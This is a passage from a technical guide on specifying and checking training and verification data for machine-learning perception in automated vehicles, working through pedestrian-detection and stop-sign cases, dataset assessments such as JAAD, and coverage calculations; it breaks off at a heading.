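| Heading | Data requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** | RQ4: every image shows a road as seen from a vehicle | The detector will see nothing else |
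| | RQ5: the crossings shown are of types found on UK roads | ODD |
| | RQ6: the pedestrians shown are of types that may use UK crossings | ODD |
| | RQ7: the image format is representative of the car's own sensors | Lenses differ in distortion and colour errors |
| | RQ8: the camera position is representative of the car's own | As for RQ7 |
| **Complete** | RQ9: a sufficient range of environmental factors | RQ2 |
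| | RQ10: a sufficient range of pedestrians | RQ2 |
| | RQ11: a sufficient range of distances, up to the one at which the car must decide | RQ1 and RQ2 |
| | RQ12: a sufficient range of occlusion (how much of a person something else hides) | RQ2 |
| | RQ13: a sufficient range of examples showing the effects of known system failures | RQ3 |
| **Accurate** | RQ14: each box includes the whole pedestrian | RQ1.2 |
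| | RQ15: each box is at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would do so | Huge boxes make free road look occupied |
| | RQ16: every pedestrian has a correct label | RQ1.1 |
| **Balanced** | RQ17: each relevant class and feature has comparable representation | ODD |

The five "relevant" requirements only determine which images to leave out, so a dataset with a single suitable photograph would meet them all. The "complete" requirements have to ensure that enough suitable images remain.

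A reviewer could not trace the reason for RQ15 back to the vehicle requirement. Boxes that are much too large make the car stop for people who are not in its way, and the example set aside unnecessary stopping.

RQ17 suits development data better than verification data. In verification data, equal numbers of wheelchair users and other adults would distort the overall miss rate, just as too many night images would.

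Gauerhof and colleagues suggest using an FMEA only in RQ13, but it is an FMEA of the system, to identify failures, such as lens damage, whose effects the images should show.

### Three of the requirements as rows

The rows below use the ten-field format. The first two lead to requirements in the paper, and the third leads to one that is not in the paper.

| Field | Distant pedestrians | Loose boxes | Crossing types |
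|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | COV-2 | LAB-2 | COV-3 |
| Pipeline step | Collect data requests | Construct ground truth | Collect data |
| Defect | Development data contain few pedestrians 50 metres or more from the camera | Boxes are taller or wider than the people in them | Development data contain no pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic |
| Condition | Somebody is on the crossing when the car is 50 metres away at 60 km/h | Somebody is waiting beside a crossing 50 metres ahead | Somebody is on a pelican crossing |
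| Effect on the detector | Misses people who appear small | Draws boxes that are too large, which can put people in the wrong place | May miss people among unfamiliar poles, lights and railings |
| Effect on the vehicle | Brakes late and hard, or does not stop | Treats the person as not being at the crossing | Does not stop |
| Severity | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| How it would be noticed | A separate miss rate for each band of distance | A second annotator redraws a sample of boxes | A count of encounters for each crossing type in the ODD |
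| Data requirement | RQ11: a sufficient range of distances | RQ14 and RQ15: the whole person is in the box, which is at most 10% too large | Development data contain at least *N* encounters at each crossing type in the ODD |
| Evidence | Encounters in each band; miss rate at 50 metres | Measured excess, reported separately for distant people; position error against a laser scanner | Count by crossing type; miss rate at each type |

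In COV-2, the condition field gives the distance at which the car has to decide, 50 metres. The data must therefore include people at that distance, and the team can derive RQ11 once it has decided what range is enough.

For LAB-2, the row shows that a box can cut off part of a pedestrian or be too large. If a box cuts off an arm, the reference position is wrong, and a test could pass a detector that breaks the 50-centimetre limit. RQ14 addresses this error. RQ15 addresses boxes that are too large, but its 10 percent limit needs to be checked against the 50-centimetre limit.

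RQ5 does not address the defect in COV-3, although it is the obvious candidate. It restricts the crossings in the data to UK types, so a dataset containing only zebra crossings complies. No other requirement mentions crossing types, unless a team counts them as "environmental factors" under RQ9. Gauerhof and colleagues nevertheless cite the lack of pelican crossings as a reason their dataset does not meet RQ5, so they evidently had a stronger requirement in mind. Writing the defect down as a row shows that this requirement is missing from the list.

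### Testing the box tolerance against the position limit

The paper does not derive the 10 percent in RQ15. Whether it is strict enough for RQ1.2 depends on the direction of the error and on how the car measures distance.

For a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, a box that is 10 percent too wide is 5 centimetres too wide. Even if all the excess is on one side, the edge of the box is off by only a tenth of the limit, so the tolerance is acceptable for position across the road.

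Distance along the road is another matter if the car infers it from the height of the box. A person of height *H* at distance *Z* appears in the image with a height of

*h* = *f* × *H* / *Z*

where *h* is in pixels and *f* is the camera's focal length, also expressed in pixels. Turned round, the distance is *Z* = *f* × *H* / *h*. A box that is 10 percent too tall makes *h* 10 percent too large, so a person at 50 metres seems to be at 50 / 1.1, or about 45.5 metres. The error of 4.5 metres is nine times the limit. To stay within 50 centimetres at that distance, the box could be only 1 percent too tall, which is half a pixel for somebody who is 50 pixels tall in the image. The 10 percent tolerance would be strict enough only for people within 5.5 metres of the car.

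Underestimating the distance to a pedestrian can make the car brake sooner, but it can also make the car miss someone who intends to cross, because under RQ1 only people within one metre of the crossing count. A pedestrian waiting at the near edge of a crossing 50 metres ahead would appear to be standing 4.5 metres short of it, and the car would treat her as not intending to cross.

The errors also would not average out, because RQ14 prohibits boxes that are too small while RQ15 permits boxes that are slightly too large. The detector therefore learns to draw oversized boxes. If boxes were 5 percent too large on average, every pedestrian 50 metres away would seem about 2.4 metres too close. A team that had measured the average excess could correct for it.

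The car in the example may avoid this because it has a stereo camera, which measures distance from how far an object shifts between the left and right images. Nearer objects shift more. The box then only indicates which part of the image to compare, so a little extra background inside it may not matter much. The same labels could therefore be good enough for this car and defective for a car with a single-lens camera. The trace should record that RQ15 assumes stereo, so that engineers know to reopen LAB-2 if a later car has only one lens.

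Even with stereo, a 50-centimetre limit is hard to meet at 50 metres. Suppose the lenses are 12 centimetres apart and the focal length is 1,400 pixels. A pedestrian's position shifts between the two images by about 3.4 pixels at 50 metres, and by only 0.03 pixels more at 49.5 metres. RQ1.2 would be easier to meet and test if it had one limit for position across the road and a looser one for distance that tightened as the car approached.

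### How a public dataset fared

Gauerhof and colleagues trained their detector on JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving), a collection of 346 short video clips of street scenes. Researchers at York University in Toronto made JAAD to study how drivers and pedestrians respond to each other. The table summarises the assessment of JAAD against the data requirements.

| Requirement | Result | Finding in 2020 |
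|---|---|---|
| RQ4–5: road images, UK crossings | Not met | No footage from the UK and no pelican crossings |
| RQ6: UK pedestrians | Not met | Children and a man with a buggy appear, but no people with disabilities; skin colour and ethnicity do not vary; no umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
| RQ7: sensor format | Met | Camera resolutions are compatible |
| RQ8: camera position | Met | Just below the mirror instead of just above it |
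| RQ9–10: environment, pedestrians | Partly met | Rain, snow and a range of ages, but no fog, sunset or running people |
| RQ11: distances | Not met | Most pedestrians are very close to the car |
| RQ12: occlusion | Partly met | Gates and cars hide some people; artificial masking could add examples |
| RQ13: system failures | Not met | No images showing the effects of failures |
| RQ14–16: boxes and labels | Unknown | No information on how anybody checked the boxes |
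| RQ17: balance | Unknown | Too little information about the number of samples for each feature |

Only the two camera requirements were clearly met, and the authors conclude that a public dataset such as JAAD is not sufficient for their scenario. They had expected this and still recommend public data for exploring a problem and refining the requirements. As intended, the list showed what was wrong with the data and, for most of the failures, what to collect next.

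The documents published with JAAD support several of these findings. The average distance from the car was 6 to 20 metres for pedestrians who were crossing or about to cross, and 20 to 45 metres for bystanders, according to Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Are They Going to Cross?*. The people who matter most to the braking decision are therefore the furthest from meeting RQ11. Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2016), in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)*, list 287 clips from the Ukrainian city of Kremenchuk and 70 from the other four locations. (Their list adds up to 357 clips, although they give the total as 346.)

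Other findings look wrong or incomplete beside the same documents.

Gauerhof and colleagues count 25 videos at designated and signalised crossings and say that each yields approximately 82,000 images, which would make about two million. York University's web page *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* gives 82,032 frames for all 346 clips. Clips therefore average 237 frames, or about eight seconds, and 25 of them would supply roughly 5,900 images. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so even 5,900 overstates the evidence, and the more useful figure is the 25 clips that show a crossing of this kind.

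Kotseruba and colleagues report a few clips from sunrise and sunset, some with the sun shining straight into the camera. They also mention people in hooded jackets or with umbrellas when describing the range of weather they tried to capture. For both sunset and umbrellas, "too few" would probably have been a more accurate finding than "none".

RQ7 passed because the resolutions were compatible, but resolution is only one part of image format. Rasouli and colleagues give fields of view between 100 and 170 degrees for the three cameras, so a distant person occupies far fewer pixels than with a narrower view at the same resolution. The assessment of RQ3 also describes JAAD's equipment as consumer video cameras, unlike the sensors traditionally used on self-driving vehicles. RQ7 should have been marked unknown until somebody had compared the fields of view and distortion.

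Under the part of the labelling rules that was available, annotators drew a single box labelled "people" where individuals in a group were hard to tell apart. Such a box can be several times wider than any one person in it, so counting it as each person's label breaks RQ15, and not counting it breaks RQ16. An engineer could have found this labelling defect from the 2017 paper without looking at any images.

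### What the miss rates measure

Gauerhof and colleagues also measured the trained detector's log-average miss rate, the metric described earlier for the night-time experiments. It was 29.03 percent for all pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall. The next table breaks the results down by the person's height in the image and by how much of the person was hidden.

| Height in the image | Not hidden | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
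|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 pixels | 46.78% | 54.12% | 62.18% |
| 75–100 pixels | 20.22% | 28.91% | 36.49% |
| 100–200 pixels | 7.96% | 16.14% | 25.72% |
| 200–400 pixels | 7.47% | 13.18% | 19.05% |
| 400–600 pixels | 10.76% | 21.18% | 31.03% |

The detector missed nearly half of the smallest people even when they were fully visible, compared with about one in thirteen of those 100 to 200 pixels tall. This is consistent with COV-2, although small people are harder to detect with any training data.

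The results are worse for RQ1 than the percentages suggest, because the smallest people in the test were probably much closer than 50 metres. Most of JAAD's clips came from a camera with a 110-degree field of view and images 1,920 pixels wide, according to Rasouli and colleagues. Ignoring lens distortion, that gives a focal length of about 670 pixels, so an adult 1.7 metres tall is 50 pixels tall at 23 metres. At 50 metres the same person would be about 23 pixels tall, too small for the test. JAAD's two descriptions of the cameras differ on which one recorded most of the clips, but the alternatives put the 50-pixel limit between 18 and 26 metres. If the test used images at their original resolution, nearly every adult in it was within the 25 metres that the car needs to brake from 60 km/h.

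The miss rates don't answer RQ1.1 either, because an average over single images cannot show whether the misses were isolated or consecutive. JAAD's labels follow each person from frame to frame, for 121 frames on average, so the data would support a test of this, but Gauerhof and colleagues lacked the software and left it to future work. For RQ1.2, these tests usually accept a detection if the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes is at least half of their combined area. A box twice as tall as the person can therefore pass, regardless of the resulting error in distance.

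A condition such as "snow" is also too broad for a row if good results in its easier cases can hide poor results in its harder ones. The log-average miss rate for the smallest unobstructed people was 39.30 percent in snow, lower than the 46.78 percent for the whole test. These figures could mislead someone checking RQ2 into thinking that the detector copes well with snow. The clips show snow lying on the ground, where a dark coat may stand out better, and Gauerhof and colleagues point out that falling snow is missing.

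### Replacing the word "sufficient"

All five completeness requirements, RQ9 to RQ13, call for a "sufficient range" of something, which is vague. "Comparable" in RQ17 and "representative" in RQ7 and RQ8 are nearly as vague. RQ14 also requires a box to be sufficiently large, but anyone can check that by looking at whether the whole person is inside it.

No dataset can clearly fail a requirement for "sufficient range". JAAD has a few clips at sunset. Without contradicting RQ9, an engineer could call that sufficient or insufficient depending on whether they wanted to use the dataset or wanted more data.

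A first requirement is more useful with a number than with the word "sufficient", even if the number is partly a guess, because the next development cycle can correct a wrong number but has nothing to correct in "sufficient". Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, apply the development cycle from ISO/PAS 8800 to a system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. They argue that nobody can derive definite performance requirements for a learned component at the outset, and that teams should begin with an incomplete specification and improve it in each cycle. This could support leaving "sufficient" in at first, but the researchers put numbers in their own description of the ODD. They set limits for a moving person, with a walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second and an acceleration of 2,000 millimetres per second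 squared, and record beside them which people they apply to.

RQ11 can have the same form. The original calls for "a sufficient range of distances from the crossing up to that required" for the car's decision. A version that can fail would be:

> The development data contain at least *N* encounters in each 10-metre distance band from 0 to 60 metres. In every encounter, a pedestrian is on a crossing or within one metre of it, and the distance is known to within one metre. No crossing supplies more than a tenth of the encounters in any band. The height of a person 50 metres away in the images is within 10 percent of their height in images from the production camera.

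The distance bands prevent a team from meeting the requirement with thousands of people all at 10 metres. They extend to 60 metres because the car must decide at 50 metres and needs some frames before that. Five frames take a sixth of a second. At 60 km/h the car travels less than three metres in that time, so the last band also allows for slower confirmation.

Counting encounters instead of images prevents the mistake with the 82,000 frames, because a clip of one person counts once, however long it lasts. The limit on each crossing is there because variety can matter more than quantity. In *It's Not All About Size*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2018) ran experiments on JAAD and other data and found that detectors trained on more diverse data worked better on other datasets, even with fewer samples. The requirement's last sentence excludes wide-angle footage in which a person at 50 metres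 is half the proper size.

*N* has not been set yet. For development data, the team can start with a guess and collect more until the miss rate at 50 metres stops falling. For verification data, *N* depends on how precisely the team needs to know the miss rate in each band.

JAAD's labels do not include the distance to each person, so nobody could sort its encounters into bands without estimating that distance. Even with the estimates, JAAD would fail in the top band for any reasonable *N*, given its reported average distances. A team would have to add a laser scanner, or another way of measuring distance, to its collection cars before the first drive.

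A dataset could meet the new requirement with only data from clear days, so RQ9 similarly needs to list the weather conditions by name. As in COV-1, the evidence for COV-2 includes a test result as well as a count. The result must show that, in verification encounters that begin beyond 50 metres, the detector misses no more than one frame in any five consecutive frames from 50 metres onwards.

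## Coverage defects: deciding which conditions the data must contain

RQ11's range came from a single quantity, the distance at which the car must decide. RQ9 is harder to rewrite because it requires a sufficient range of "environmental factors", which a team has to name before it can quantify them. In SOTIF, engineers do this through triggering-condition analysis. They list the factors that can vary in a scene, relate each one to a weakness of the sensor or detector, and judge how the vehicle would behave as a result. They then write a coverage row and a data requirement for each condition that better data could help with.

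### From a scene factor to a coverage row

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) applies the first three steps to SPIDER, a robot vehicle that brakes when its laser scanners find an obstacle. Its operational design domain (ODD) is a one-way road in clear weather, with a stationary object at the end.

They built a database of conditions from the list of scene factors in ISO 21448 and a British standard. It branches from broad categories to specific conditions, such as from weather to snow to heavy snow. They then added one condition at a time to the ODD and discussed with the developers whether it would disturb the sensing, the software that interprets the readings, the decision or the braking. Considering each condition alone makes the cause of a hazard easy to identify but leaves out combinations.

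The table summarises three of their entries. SPIDER uses its laser readings to map the occupied space around it, so the last column, which is not theirs, is written as if SPIDER used a learned detector instead.

| Condition | Weakness | Possible behaviour | Proposed remedy | What better data could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | The scanners see less far | Hits the obstacle | Add radar | Little, if no signal returns from the obstacle |
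| Heavy fog | Droplets look like objects | Brakes for nothing | Better algorithms, more sensors | Teach the detector to ignore droplets |
| Heavy rain | A wet road lengthens the braking distance | Hits the obstacle | Detect rain and assume weaker braking | Nothing for the brakes |

Only the fog entry leads directly to a coverage row. Czarnecki and Kuwajima offer a way to sort the others by asking whether a condition changes what the sensors receive, and whether it affects the harm that follows from wrong behaviour. An obstacle's colour can change the image without making a collision worse, while road friction affects the collision but not the image. Triggering conditions always change what the sensors receive, so the conditions to look for in the data are those that do. Friction belongs in the performance limit instead, because on a wet road the detector has to work from further away, and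 the data must then include more distant objects.

A condition's boundary should also reflect its effect on detection. SPIDER's worksheet defines snow as heavy when visibility is below 500 metres and precipitation exceeds 5 millimetres an hour. The paper's formula and settings give the robot a stopping distance of about 40 metres from 50 km/h. Recordings with 450 metres of visibility could count as heavy snow even though the obstacle might be easy to detect at 40 metres. A coverage row should therefore describe snow by how far the sensor can still see.

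### What expert checklists add

The analysis is limited by its list of factors. SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*). A checklist helps engineers turn unknown hazardous scenarios into known ones.

The most systematic checklist for cameras is *CV-HAZOP* (2015), in which Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the HAZOP method to computer vision in general. They followed light from its source through the air to an object, into the camera and on to the algorithm, and divided this path into seven locations with 52 parameters in total, such as the transparency of the air or the texture of an object. Combining each parameter with 17 guidewords gave 884 prompts. For example, combining "no" with "texture" could lead to a blank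 wall on which an algorithm finds nothing to match. Some prompts led to several hazards and others to none, and the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts needed a year to produce it.

To use the list, a team selects the entries that apply to its task and looks for each one in the dataset. For stereo vision, Zendel and colleagues judged 289 entries relevant and searched three public datasets for them.

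| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The percentages are calculated from their counts. KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, has about eight times as many image pairs as Middlebury 2014 but only a third more hazards, which shows that a dataset's size is a poor measure of its coverage.

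To check whether the hazards mattered, Zendel and colleagues also ran six stereo algorithms. In every case, the error rate was higher in the marked areas than over whole images, by between 5 and 123 percent. The comparison was weaker on KITTI because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances also worked poorly on reflections and dark materials. It covered 37 percent of the marked areas and 46 percent of the images overall. Test data can thus be sparsest where the detector most needs testing. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel and colleagues later applied a tailored checklist to five stereo datasets and again found that frames with hazards tended to be difficult. They also published a list of test cases that all five datasets lacked.

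A list of physical hazards may still omit weaknesses a detector acquired in training. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, warn that these weaknesses can lead to more critical behaviour than the external influences engineers usually suspect. The reflective strips in the IIHS tests may have exposed such a weakness.

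### Searching the detector's mistakes for new conditions

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, look for detector mistakes that the known conditions do not explain. Their data came from a car with four laser scanners on its roof, driven mostly on European highways, and their detector was a neural network that detected other vehicles.

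Two experts first drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each effect has a table of probabilities. In their diagram, weather affects the road surface and the lighting, which affect reflections. Reflections, occlusion and truncation (an object extending beyond the edge of the view) then affect whether the detector misses a vehicle. The researchers filled in the tables by counting. The probability of a miss under a given set of conditions was the number of misses under those conditions divided by the number of vehicles seen under them. They used a randomly chosen 80 percent of the data for this and searched the other 20 percent as follows:

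1. For each vehicle, look up the probability that the network gives to what actually happened.
2. Find the share of the training examples to which the network gives an equally low or lower probability. This is the p-value, and a small one marks a surprising event. (Ties give a range of values, which the researchers count fractionally.)
3. Flag a scene if more than 5 percent of its vehicles have p-values below 5 percent.

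Suppose the network assigns a 2 percent probability to missing a car in full view with no reflections, and only 3 percent of the training examples were at least that unlikely. Missing such a car then has a p-value of 3 percent. In a scene with 40 cars, one or two surprising events would be unremarkable, but three would flag the scene.

The method flagged 3.68 percent of the test scenes on average, few enough for the experts to look at each. In the search for surprising misses, they proposed a new condition in 33 scenes and had no explanation for 29. Traffic density and vehicle dimensions came up most often, in 20 scenes each. The experts also found five scenes with cars loaded on a trailer and eight with labelling defects.

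To test a candidate, the researchers added it to the network, recalculated the tables and counted the flagged scenes again. A lower count means the candidate explains some of the surprises.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −25% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +8% | Rejected |
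| Vehicle activity (such as parked or moving) affects misses | +29% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban setting affects misses | −4% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.5% | Inconclusive |

The urban result was inconclusive because only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from urban roads. For a car that will drive in towns, this is a coverage defect, and the row should require urban recordings before any conclusion about urban driving is drawn.

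The search has limits, several of which Adee and colleagues acknowledge. An unrecorded third factor could explain the effect of traffic density. Testing a candidate also requires labels, and there were none for cars on trailers. A more serious limit for coverage is that the method can flag only scenes that are in the data, so it can't flag snow if no one drove in it. A team therefore needs a checklist to cover conditions missing from the data, as well as the search to find conditions missing from the checklist. The checklist is the natural place to begin because the search requires a trained detector.

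### The stop-sign case

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a list of conditions all the way to a dataset. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the case in January 2025. It covers the stop-sign detector for British roads that Paterson and colleagues also use, and works from three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** the detector correctly detects stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, in their correct location, in 95 percent of frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
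- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign on the path, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** it places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR2 needs rewriting because, read literally, it would allow a false detection in 98 percent of frames without a stop sign. It presumably means that more than 99 percent of those frames must be free of false detections. Even then, a false stop sign could appear about every three seconds at 30 frames per second, so the component that receives the detections has to filter out isolated ones.

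Hawkins replaces the three with one requirement on the detector, MLR1, that its mean average precision (mAP) in detecting a stop sign be at least 0.90. A second, MLR2, says that it must reach this score across six features of the environment:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
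| Obscuration of the sign | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

The list does not include distance, although SR1 depends on it. A dataset could cover every level of all six features even if every sign were 20 metres away.

### Whether 0.90 can stand in for 95 percent of frames

Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports, or one minus the miss rate. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the vehicle ignores boxes below some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds. mAP averages it over object classes and sometimes over several definitions of a correct box.

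Two invented detectors, tested only on frames with a stop sign within 80 metres, show the difficulty.

| Detector | Precision | Highest recall | Average precision | Can it meet SR1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 90% | 0.90 | No, it misses one sign in ten |
| B | 92% up to its highest recall | 98% | 0.90 | Yes |

Both satisfy MLR1. Raising the limit to 0.95 would exclude A, because average precision cannot exceed the highest recall. But a detector could pass that limit and still reach the required recall only at a threshold too low to use on the road. Averaging over classes would be worse. If 42 of the dataset's 43 sign classes scored 0.92 and stop signs scored 0.10, the mean would still be 0.90.

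Position raises a similar problem. The score accepts a box if it overlaps the labelled one enough, and Hawkins notes that the team must relate this overlap to the distance in SR3. He would show that any overlap poor enough to violate the mAP limit also violates SR3, which would establish that the limit is not too strict. For safety, the team needs to show the reverse, that any position error above 1.2 metres makes the overlap poor enough to fail. This may not be true, because the usual overlap test accepts a box with half the area of the correct one. A car that inferred distance from the size of that box would place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres.

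The mAP score is useful for comparing candidate models, as Hawkins does. Evidence for SR1 should instead be the share of frames in which the detector finds the sign within 80 metres, measured separately for each condition at the threshold the vehicle will use. A limit on persistent misses is also necessary. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest that one could specify a hazardous pattern of errors as the total time without a detection during an approach, whether in one gap or several.

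### Five data requirements and how the team checked them

The dataset contains about 52,000 images from German roads. Hawkins sets five example requirements on it and describes a check for each.

| Requirement | Check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **DR1:** images are sufficiently representative of those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera, but with comparable performance and the same resolution | The mounting position, which Hawkins also says should match |
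| **DR2:** all road signs shown are signs found on UK roads | The team removed images of signs that do not apply in the UK | Whether any UK signs are missing |
| **DR3:** each box contains the entire sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for annotators; random samples of the boxes | How many errors are acceptable |
| **DR4:** an equal number of samples for each sign in the UK regulations | The team merged rare wildlife signs and discarded surplus speed-limit signs | Whether the vehicle needs to tell the merged signs apart |
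| **DR5:** samples represent each viable combination of the six features | Too few images showed heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones | Which combinations are missing |

Removing the German signs satisfies the wording of DR2, because the requirement only restricts what may appear in the data, as RQ5 did for crossings, but it doesn't add any British signs. A British give-way sign has words on it, while a German one is blank. If the team deletes the German signs, the training data contains no give-way signs, and if the team keeps them, the detector learns a version without the words. A second requirement should list every sign in the ODD and set a minimum number of encounters with each in the UK.

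Merging the wildlife signs makes the class sizes more equal by changing the task, since the detector no longer has to distinguish a deer from a toad. That may be harmless if the vehicle slows down equally for both. But it is a decision about the vehicle's behaviour, so the trace should record that someone responsible for that behaviour agreed to it. The merged class can also hide the original gap, for example if 990 of its 1,000 images show deer. DR4 also remains unmet as written, because it requires equal numbers of each sign in the regulations.

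If the team discards surplus images of speed-limit signs at random, it may lose the few taken in heavy rain and create a new coverage defect. It should instead discard daytime images taken in dry weather, which are plentiful.

### How large "each viable combination" is

The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations of levels. If all 43 sign classes must appear in each combination, the dataset needs 74,304 kinds of image, but the team has about 52,000 images. Adding the missing distance factor in four bands would raise the number to 297,216. (These calculations are not Hawkins's.) *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) also describes the number of subgroups growing exponentially with the number of ODD dimensions.

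One image of each kind would prove little anyway. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, give the minimum number of independent examples needed to show that an error rate is below a limit *α*, when none of the examples contains an error:

*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*)

Here *δ* is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. If *δ* and the maximum acceptable failure rate are both 5 percent, a test needs 59 encounters without a failure. Testing all 1,728 combinations for stop signs alone this way would take 101,952 encounters.

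Patel and Jung ran into this limit with a laser-based car detector. They set confidence thresholds that kept wrong detections below a limit in one condition, then tested the thresholds in another. When they counted single frames, thresholds set at near distance and in clear weather often let wrong detections exceed a 10 percent limit at far distance and in rain, respectively. But frames from one recording are not independent, and when they counted whole recordings, almost every comparison was undecided. The nuScenes driving dataset has 150 validation scenes, 24 of them in daytime rain, but a 1 percent limit requires at least 299 scenes just to select a threshold.

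There are three ways to make the list shorter.

**Excluding impossible combinations.** The word "viable" in DR5 already permits a team to exclude impossible combinations. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool for testing driving software, lets engineers write constraints that do this. Excluding glare in medium or high fog, for example, would remove 648 combinations and leave 1,080, or 46,440 over the 43 classes, which is still nearly one for every image. However, a team may exclude a combination that is only rare. Low sun can shine through a heavy shower, but once a team has excluded rain with glare, nobody will look for it again. The team should therefore record each exclusion with its reason, so that a single photograph of the combination can overturn it.

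**Pairwise coverage** requires the data to contain every pair of levels from two different features, such as high fog with a dark sky, but not every larger combination. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines the general measure as the share of all possible combinations of *t* parameters that a test set covers, and pairwise coverage is the case where *t* is two. The six features form 183 pairs of levels, and each image covers 15 of them. At least 16 combinations of all six features are necessary, because each of the four rain levels must appear with each of the four fog levels, and 25 well-chosen combinations are enough. If the 43 signs are added as a seventh feature, 172 are enough.

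The smaller set leaves out some larger combinations. Fog, ambient light and obscuration have 36 combinations, so a set of 25 must omit at least 11, which might include a half-hidden sign in dense fog after dark. The method comes from software testing, where running a case once can be enough to expose a fault. A detector may succeed on one image and fail on the next, so each selected combination needs many encounters. At 59 each, 25 combinations need 1,475 encounters.

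**Risk-based selection.** Experts can pick the combinations they consider most dangerous. Hawkins does this for the verification data, adding cases that are difficult for human drivers or earlier automated systems, such as obscured signs in fog and low light. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) describes a related CV-HAZOP proposal to weight each hazard by its criticality when calculating coverage. Risk-based selection focuses effort where a failure would do most harm, but it is not systematic and can miss weaknesses that human drivers do not share.

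These methods are best used together, because each compensates for something that another omits. The pairs provide a base that does not depend on anybody's judgement of risk, and the experts add the larger combinations that the pairs leave out. DR5 could then read:

> The development data contain at least *N* encounters with a stop sign for every pair of levels from two different features, counting distance as a feature, unless the team has recorded why the pair cannot occur in the ODD. They also contain at least *N* encounters for each larger combination on the list of high-risk cases. The team counts synthetic images separately.

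The rows below show how a pair and a larger combination would look in the ten-field format. Both are reconstructions, since Hawkins does not use a worksheet.

| Field | Heavy rain in the dark | Fog, darkness and a hidden sign |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | COV-4 | COV-5 |
| Pipeline step | Collect data requests | Collect data requests |
| Defect | Development data contain too few stop signs in heavy rain after dark | Development data contain no half-hidden stop signs in dense fog after dark |
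| Condition | The car approaches a stop sign at night in heavy rain | A hedge covers half of a stop sign on a foggy night |
| Effect on the detector | Finds the sign in fewer frames, or only when close | May not find the sign at all |
| Effect on the vehicle | Brakes late or enters the junction | Enters the junction without stopping |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| How it would be noticed | Separate SR1 results for each pair of rain and light levels | A dedicated test; separate results for fog, light and obscuration would not show it |
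| Data requirement | The pairwise part of DR5 | The high-risk part of DR5 |
| Evidence | Number of encounters; share of frames with a detection, on real images | The same, or a restriction of the ODD |

### What the haze result shows

Hawkins expects fog to be particularly difficult for the camera on the target vehicle. To test the chosen model, the team added increasing amounts of artificial haze to images and measured the mAP with DeepCert, a method for checking robustness. The mAP stayed at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

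MLR2 requires the score to hold in fog that is "none, low, med, high", but nothing connects those words to the haze level of 0.5. A rough calculation suggests that the gap between them could be large. Suppose that 0.5 means an even mix of the original image and a uniform pale colour, as in a common simple model of haze. In real fog, the share of light that reaches the camera directly from an object falls with distance. If visibility *V* is the distance at which 5 percent gets through, the share at distance *d* is 0.05 raised to the power *d*/*V*. At a visibility of 200 metres, the boundary of heavy fog in the worksheet by Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, only 30 percent of the light from a sign 80 metres away gets through, a haze level of 0.7. The level reaches 0.5 at 46 metres, so on these assumptions the model would keep its score for signs within that distance, a little over half the distance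 in SR1.

Hawkins also says that verification should show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze test compares the model with the 0.90 limit, so it can't show this unless somebody measures how well human drivers do on the same images.

A single limit also doesn't describe what happens beyond it. The score might sink gradually to 0.85, or the detector might stop finding signs altogether. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that no single noise threshold suited all driving scenarios for models that control a car directly from images and language. It recommends recording each scenario's threshold and how severe the failures are above it. For fog, the team could likewise record the visibility at which the detector stops meeting SR1 and the share of signs it still finds in thicker fog.

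### When synthetic images can close a row

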